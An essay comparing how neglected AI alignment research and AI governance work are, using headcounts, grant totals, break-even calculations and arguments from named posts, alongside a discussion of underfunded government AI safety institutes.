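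The White House has considered a different approach. According to Daws, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already pay for a similar body, which writes and enforces rules under the supervision of a government agency. Such an organisation could hire quickly and offer good salaries, but it would be funded by the companies it judged. Its budget might match the FAA's within a year, but that would show little about whether anyone could stop a dangerous release.

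### What a private donor's dollar can do

Donors usually cannot increase American oversight by a tenth just by adding $1 million to CAISI's $10 million. An agency needs legal authority to accept gifts, and few people would trust a regulator that depended on private donors for its inspectors' salaries. A donor will usually have to pay for something else, such as a campaign for a larger public budget.

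Suppose a $1 million campaign raises by 5 percentage points the chance that Congress grants the extra $16 million. The expected gain for the centre's first year is $800,000, less than the campaign cost. If the increase were 20 points, the expected gain would be $3.2 million. The value of the donation depends on that change in probability, which can't be inferred from the size of the gap.

A donor may change little in this case, because the government and a leading developer already support the request. NIST's budget submission would cut the agency's total funding by more than half, and its only programme increase is for AI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the requested total for the centre at $28 million, slightly above the $27 million in the submission. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop,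 2026), and OpenAI has also asked for more money for it.

The centre may have more serious problems than a shortage of money. It hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would begin answering to White House advisers. Some critics fear that politics could now affect the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. NIST expects the extra funding to double the number of testing reports published in 2027, from four to eight. But the centre has stopped publishing such reports, and officials could still keep them private if its budget grew.

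Britain has provided much more money and has different problems. The institute pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and some staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The government is also replacing the department the institute belonged to. Computer Weekly quotes the peer Lionel Tarassenko saying that any such organisation takes 12 months to get going, long enough to produce three generations of frontier models. A donation can't speed up a government reorganisation or give the institute a legal right to see models.

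Private money can still fund work that supports these bodies, such as an independent tester whose methods officials adopt, or lawyers who draft a bill giving the institute guaranteed access. Neither project's value depends on whether the FAA has 180 times CAISI's budget. Someone choosing a job, by contrast, can add to the staff directly. One more person raises the workforce of a centre of 16 by 6%, compared with 1% at an institute of 100. But before choosing the smaller one, they should find out who would be in charge and whether anyone outside government would see their results.

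## How the choices change which field looks more neglected

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts 604 people in technical work and 489 in governance, so governance looks slightly more neglected. Moving 58 people from the technical list to the governance list would reverse this, and 100 people on the technical list could reasonably go on either. These 100 work at the UK AI Security Institute (50), METR (31) and Apollo Research (19), where they test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They run experiments on models, as alignment researchers do, but governments and companies use the results to decide what is safe to release. *PSA* doesn't count capability evaluations as alignment work.

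If these evaluators count as governance, the totals become 504 for alignment and 589 for governance, so alignment is the more neglected field. The next table shows the effect of other choices. The gap is the larger figure divided by the smaller one.

| What counts | Technical | Governance | Looks more neglected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as published | 604 | 489 | Governance | 1.24 |
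| Evaluators as governance | 504 | 589 | Alignment | 1.17 |
| Only advocates as governance | 604 | 79 | Governance | 7.6 |
| Only direct alignment research as technical (300 people assumed) | 300 | 489 | Alignment | 1.6 |
| Only direct alignment research and only advocates | 300 | 79 | Governance | 3.8 |
| Larger safety teams at AI developers | 892 | 489 | Governance | 1.8 |
| A broad pool for governance (500 more people assumed) | 604 | 989 | Alignment | 1.6 |
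| Broad pools for both (500 more people assumed in each) | 1,104 | 989 | Governance | 1.1 |
| Coefficient Giving's technical and policy grants in 2025 | $157M | $140M | Governance | 1.1 |
| The same grants plus expected pledges ($1.8 billion a year, 70% of it technical, both assumed) | $1,417M | $680M | Governance | 2.1 |
| Person-years so far | 3,490 | 2,860 | Governance | 1.2 |
| Person-years that are still useful (research loses 37% a year and governance nothing, both assumed) | 1,250 | 2,170 | Alignment | 1.7 |

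The largest gap comes from counting only organisations labelled as advocacy in the headcount. Those labels are rough. The 79 people counted this way include 5 at the AI Futures Project, which mostly writes forecasts, while Encode AI, which campaigns for safety laws, is labelled "governance". The head of CeSIA estimates that about a fifth of 500 governance people are advocates, which gives 100 advocates instead of 79, and a gap of 6.

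The figure of 300 direct alignment researchers is one reading of "a few hundred", the estimate by a commenter on *PSA*. Alignment looks more neglected when those researchers are compared with everyone in governance, but governance looks more neglected again, by a factor of 3.8, when they are compared with advocates alone.

Counting the broad pools also changes the comparison, but in the other direction. The extra 500 people in governance represent a much larger number of law professors, civil servants and product-safety inspectors who each do a little of the work a newcomer would do. Alignment looks more neglected if only governance gets this addition, but the two fields are almost equal if academic computer scientists also add 500 people to the technical side.

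The headcount lists 85 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The figure for larger developer teams replaces them with the 373 people Olson counted at those three companies and xAI. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* gives an even higher total of 1,250 safety researchers worldwide in 2025. If all of them did technical work, the gap would be 2.6.

The 70% share of pledges assigned to technical work is a guess. A different share would change the size of the gap, but governance would still come out as more neglected as long as technical work got at least half of the money.

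### How large an advantage cancels the gap

Under logarithmic returns, the good the next person does equals the field's importance times its tractability, divided by the number of people already in it. Each gap in the table therefore also gives a break-even point. With 604 people in alignment and 489 in the other field, the next person does equal good in either if importance times tractability is 24% higher for alignment. With 604 and 79, it has to be 7.6 times as high. If returns follow a square root instead, the break-even points fall to 11% higher and 2.8 times as high.

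Suppose that doubling all technical work would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5%. For governance to be as good a choice for the next person, doubling governance work would have to cut the risk by about 4%. For advocacy, doubling the number of advocates would have to cut the risk by only 0.65%, because doubling their number takes 79 more people.

Nobody can estimate these percentages well enough to tell 4% from 5%. 80,000 Hours allows for values from about 1% to 100%, depending on the problem. The 24% gap is therefore too small to help choose between the fields, even if everyone in the headcount is classified correctly. A gap of 7.6 is large enough to matter, but someone who is optimistic about alignment and pessimistic about politics could still reject it.

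The two fields can also differ a little in importance. Governance can reduce the danger from people who misuse an AI that does exactly what they ask, which better alignment may not do. If such misuse made up a fifth of catastrophic risk and alignment work did nothing about it, governance could address 1.25 times as much risk as alignment. That would more than cancel the 17% gap in alignment's favour that appears when evaluators are counted as governance. In practice the difference is smaller, because some technical work also prevents misuse, for instance by training models to refuse dangerous requests.

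Researchers disagree much more about tractability. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work when current strategies would be enough. Dickens, in *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap* (2025), says that we understand alignment well enough to know we are nowhere close to solving it. Either view lowers the value of adding another alignment researcher, because the work is either nearly done or unlikely to be finished. Alignment research is most valuable if current methods aren't enough but a few thousand more person-years of work would solve the problem.

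The same pattern appeared in the discussion of *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* (2024). The post recommended governance partly because aligning AI is hard. One commenter thought alignment was turning out to be much easier than people expected in 2015, and another pointed out that this also favoured governance. The first commenter replied that the difficulty still affects which governance work is worth doing, because governments need ways to delay AI until researchers are confident in it if alignment is very hard, while preventing misuse and war matters more if it is easy.

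### The case that governance is more neglected

Dickens argues that technical research is much better funded than policy work. Philanthropists give more to it, and AI companies pay for a lot of safety research. The companies also spend on policy, but Dickens treats most of that spending as harmful because it opposes safety rules. Leaving the harmful spending out of the count is fair under the rule that R should include only resources that do the work a newcomer would do.

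The evidence for this argument is thin, however. Dickens admits to not seriously trying to estimate how much goes to research and how much to policy. Coefficient Giving's two teams gave nearly equal amounts in 2025, so the argument depends mainly on company spending. Only part of a company's research budget should count if its researchers mostly improve current chatbots, because that leaves a lot of work for outsiders to do on aligning superintelligence.

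The case is strongest for advocacy. Rethink Priorities, which commissioned Dickens's report, says in its summary that work on getting governments and companies to adopt safety measures receives less than 10% as much money as research. Jason Green-Lowe, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, reached a similar conclusion by looking at staffing. In the series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), he counted 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates in American AI governance, based on job titles on websites and LinkedIn. That is 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

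The count leaves out civil servants, most professors and the ten people at Green-Lowe's own organisation, which was about to run out of money. Even if all ten were advocates, including them would lower the ratio only to 3.1 researchers per advocate. Some researchers also brief politicians. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates, which still left almost three researchers for each advocate.

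Green-Lowe thinks this ratio is backwards, and compares the field to a building crew, where a surveyor is worth having in a crew of a thousand but should be putting up walls in a crew of two. Similarly, if the purpose of policy research is to make advocates more effective, its value grows with the number of advocates. A report that makes every advocate 1% more effective is worth about half an advocate when there are 56, and more than five when there are 560.

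But the ratio of 3.6 is a comparison within governance, so it doesn't show whether governance is more neglected than alignment. In a reply to a commenter, Green-Lowe had no complaint about technical research and expected companies to adopt most good safety ideas soon after someone invents them. Anyone who uses advocacy's small size to argue that governance is more neglected has to compare 79 advocates with 604 technical people, and then explain why the whole technical field should be compared with only a sixth of governance.

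A 2026 EA Forum post for donors compares grants to research and training groups, including $36.6 million for Redwood Research and nearly $40 million for the fellowship programme MATS, with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's action fund spent on lobbying in 2025. The contrast is real but exaggerated, because the post sets some of the largest research grants against one group's lobbying spending. The same post mentions a $20 million gift from Anthropic to the campaign group Public First Action, more than half the size of Redwood's grant. A less dramatic sign of a shortage comes from a commenter who had worked in lobbying for five or six years, wanted to move into AI safety in Britain, and had seen only one or two suitable jobs in the previous 6–12 months.

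#### Policies that nobody has drafted

Unused ideas are better evidence than either count, because they show which work remains undone. *An Activist View of AI Governance* lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but that, as far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail to implement. In 2020, for example, the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that AI companies promise to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. Five years later, nobody had written a clause a company could add to its charter. Others had proposed a crisis hotline between the United States and China without saying who would answer it or how they would recognise a faked call.

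One commenter thought a long list of undrafted ideas was healthy, because many policies that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. They considered only four of the eleven ideas clearly good, and one of those four not urgent. Green-Lowe was happy for the field to propose five or ten times as many ideas as it drafts, but not for it to spend five or ten times as many hours proposing as drafting, since having an idea should take much less time than writing a law.

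The backlog is a good reason to hire people who can draft legislation. It is a weaker reason to hire more campaigners, because they need finished proposals to campaign for, and it suggests that another general paper on AI policy would add little.

Other arguments for choosing governance don't depend on how many people work on it. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* says that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, that outsiders can't study the most advanced models, and that companies may ignore a safeguard that slows them down. These would be reasons to avoid alignment research even if nobody else were doing it, so they belong under tractability.

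### The case that alignment is more neglected

Some people expect governments to regulate AI without much encouragement. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote *PSA*) argued this in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), soon after President Biden's executive order and an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI grew more powerful, and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules before 2035 for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Barnett concluded that people worried about AI should spend their effort on problems that society will not solve by itself.

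Barnett mainly recommended less public campaigning and more work on making rules precise, because legislators often regulate technology badly. Barnett also suggested that society might deal with deceptive AI, one part of the alignment problem, without further help from the AI safety community. The post did not conclude that everyone should move to alignment, but readers who accept its premise can easily conclude that governance will soon be crowded.

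One commenter objected that the new policies "did not 'just happen'", since people in AI safety had worked hard for them. Another tested this by looking at China, where those people have less influence. China still regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023, though the tests it required did not focus on catastrophic risks. Governments seem to regulate AI on their own, but China's example doesn't show that they will regulate the most dangerous possibilities without being asked. Since that discussion, the EU has gained the power to fine developers and restrict their models, but President Trump has revoked Biden's order and tried to stop states from regulating AI.

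Barnett counts work that others will probably do later, which is reasonable for a problem with a deadline. The same rule must then apply to alignment. Companies already do a lot of work that used to concern only a few safety researchers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as it became a standard method and stopped being a safety topic.

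At the growth rates fitted to the 2025 headcount, total effort after another five years would be about 9,000 person-years in technical work and 8,000 in governance. If governments added 200 officials for those five years, the totals would be equal, and if companies also added 200 researchers, the original gap would return. Forecasts of what governments and companies will do are far too uncertain to show which field would have the higher total when the gap is this small.

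Manifund notes that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded private donors. Someone who relies on others to fill a gap should therefore ask who would pay. A government may hire inspectors as AI becomes more important to voters, but it will not pay for a campaign against its own policy. A company has little reason to pay for alignment theory that may not help with its next product.

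Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, gives a reason to favour alignment that depends on the politics of the time. In March 2025, Fox saw little public demand for AI safety rules and strong pressure on governments to win a race. Funding for alignment research seemed easier to win than costly regulation, because the research was cheap and both parties could support it as protection against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. Fox estimated global spending on alignment at less than $400 million a year.

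That estimate combined $176 million from philanthropists, companies and universities, $100 million for government institutes and a generous margin for error. Funding has grown since, and the public has become more worried about AI. But even if both of Fox's descriptions were accurate in 2025, only alignment's small budget shows that a field is neglected. The political obstacles would make governance less tractable however many people worked on it.

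#### How much reaches the core problem

Alignment looks most neglected under the narrowest counts. In 2023, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* counted about 7 researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of around 400 people, and found that very little research anywhere dealt with the core difficulties. A 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants similarly argued that little of its technical funding went to the core problem.

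Technical safety work now gets much more money. The same funder, renamed Coefficient Giving, more than tripled its technical safety grants between 2024 and 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute has also chosen the first 60 recipients of funding from its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025.

This growth doesn't resolve the complaint, because much of the money pays for other work. Redwood's $36.6 million, for instance, supports research on AI control, which *PSA* classes with policy and evaluations as indirect work. Someone who accepts that classification could see technical funding triple without counting many more alignment researchers.

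Several commenters on *PSA* rejected its classification. The one who counted a few hundred alignment researchers agreed that most people work on gradual improvements, with far less investment in methods that would work for AI of any ability, but thought that gradual improvements still count as alignment. This commenter also suggested that studying deliberately misaligned models may be one of the best ways to work on the problem. Another found it inconsistent to include the Alignment Research Center's ambitious form of interpretability but leave out people extending current methods.

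Part of the disagreement is about the goal. One commenter distinguished methods that work for AI of any ability from methods that work only for the earliest superintelligent systems. The second goal may be much easier, and may be enough if those systems have time to help align their successors. In that case, many of the people who improve today's models are already doing what a newcomer would do, and the count should include them. If the methods must work for AI of any ability, the field is tiny. *PSA* later changed its title because the original seemed unnecessarily provocative, and stated a neutral position on whether more people should do direct alignment work.

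### Whether these are the right units

Differences within each field are much larger than the difference between them. The categories in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* give these totals for some of the smaller groups:

| Kind of work | People in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Non-technical research | 161 |
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| AI control | 11 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 8 |
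| Support for whistleblowers | 5 |

Interpretability has 15 times as many people as agent foundations, whereas technical work as a whole has 1.24 times as many as governance. The numbers are rough because each organisation gets a single label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count under interpretability. A few organisations don't fit either field. Epoch AI is on both the technical and governance lists, with 5 technical and 20 non-technical staff. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is listed as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation that started the same year.

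Anyone choosing a job or a grant is choosing among these smaller groups, so it makes sense to compare them. But dividing a field into smaller parts can make each part look more neglected without changing the value of an additional person. Suppose a field of 500 people consists of ten equally useful specialities with 50 people each. The value of 1/R is ten times as high for each speciality as for the whole field, but doubling one speciality brings only a tenth as much progress as doubling the field, so the two differences cancel out.

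The same reasoning applies to advocates, who make up 79 of the 489 people in governance, or 16%. If each kind of work has its own logarithmic returns, adding an advocate does more good than spreading one more person's work across governance in its current proportions only if doubling advocacy would bring more than 16% of the progress that doubling all governance work would. Many people who think laws are necessary would accept that doubling advocacy would bring that much. For whistleblower support, which has 5 people, the threshold is 1%.

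Different kinds of work can also lack different resources. *Survey of AI safety* reports that talent, not funding, currently limits the field, which particularly needs experienced people who can found and lead organisations. The lobbyist who couldn't find a job suggests that some advocacy lacks funding rather than willing people. A single figure for all of governance would hide this difference and could mislead both donors and jobseekers.

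The choice may not need to be limited to these two fields. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* suggests that an additional person would generally add more by preparing society for advanced AI in other ways than by working on technical safety or safety governance, especially if they can focus on something totally neglected. That may be right for someone able to start a field, but 1/R is a poor guide when R is close to zero.

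### When progress in one field helps the other

The formula treats alignment and governance as separate, but a safety method and a rule that makes companies use it can each be useless without the other. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers find a reliable way to align advanced AI in time, and an independent 10% chance that governments make every leading company use it. If a good outcome needs both, its chance is 6%. Raising the first chance by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to that 6%, and raising the second by one point adds 0.6.

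Now suppose either would be enough, because companies will adopt a good method voluntarily and governments could stop dangerous AI without one. The chance of a good outcome is 64%. One more point on alignment adds 0.9 points to that chance, and one more on government action adds 0.4. Governance has gone from six times as valuable as alignment to less than half as valuable, although the number of people in each field has not changed.

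Which case is closer to the truth depends on the policy and the method. A law that requires companies to test for deception needs both researchers who can design such a test and officials who can enforce the result. A treaty to halt development could work for a while without any progress in alignment. Companies may adopt an inexpensive safety method voluntarily, as they did with RLHF, but they will probably adopt one that makes a model slower or less capable only if a law requires it.

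*Position* (2024) argues that current regulatory proposals urgently need targeted technical research. Governments can require developers to register AI systems, disclose information or seek approval before selling a product. Badly designed rules may leave products unsafe while compliance costs burden researchers and protect large companies from smaller competitors. An engineer who makes a test reliable can therefore make a regulator more effective. The headcount would include this engineer under technical work, but much of the benefit would come through governance.

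Governance work can bring money to alignment in return. Fox proposed an international fund for alignment research, and estimated that if 11 countries each contributed 1% of their government research and development spending, world spending on alignment would rise almost tenfold. From Fox's starting figure of $400 million, that is an increase of roughly $3.6 billion a year. If 20 campaigners raised the chance of such a fund by one percentage point, their expected contribution would be $36 million for each year the fund ran, or $1.8 million per campaigner. They would count as governance staff, although all the money they raised would go to alignment.

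Fox doesn't assume the research would succeed. If a large, well-funded effort failed to align advanced AI, policymakers would learn that they could not rely on a technical solution, and campaigners for a halt would have a much stronger argument.
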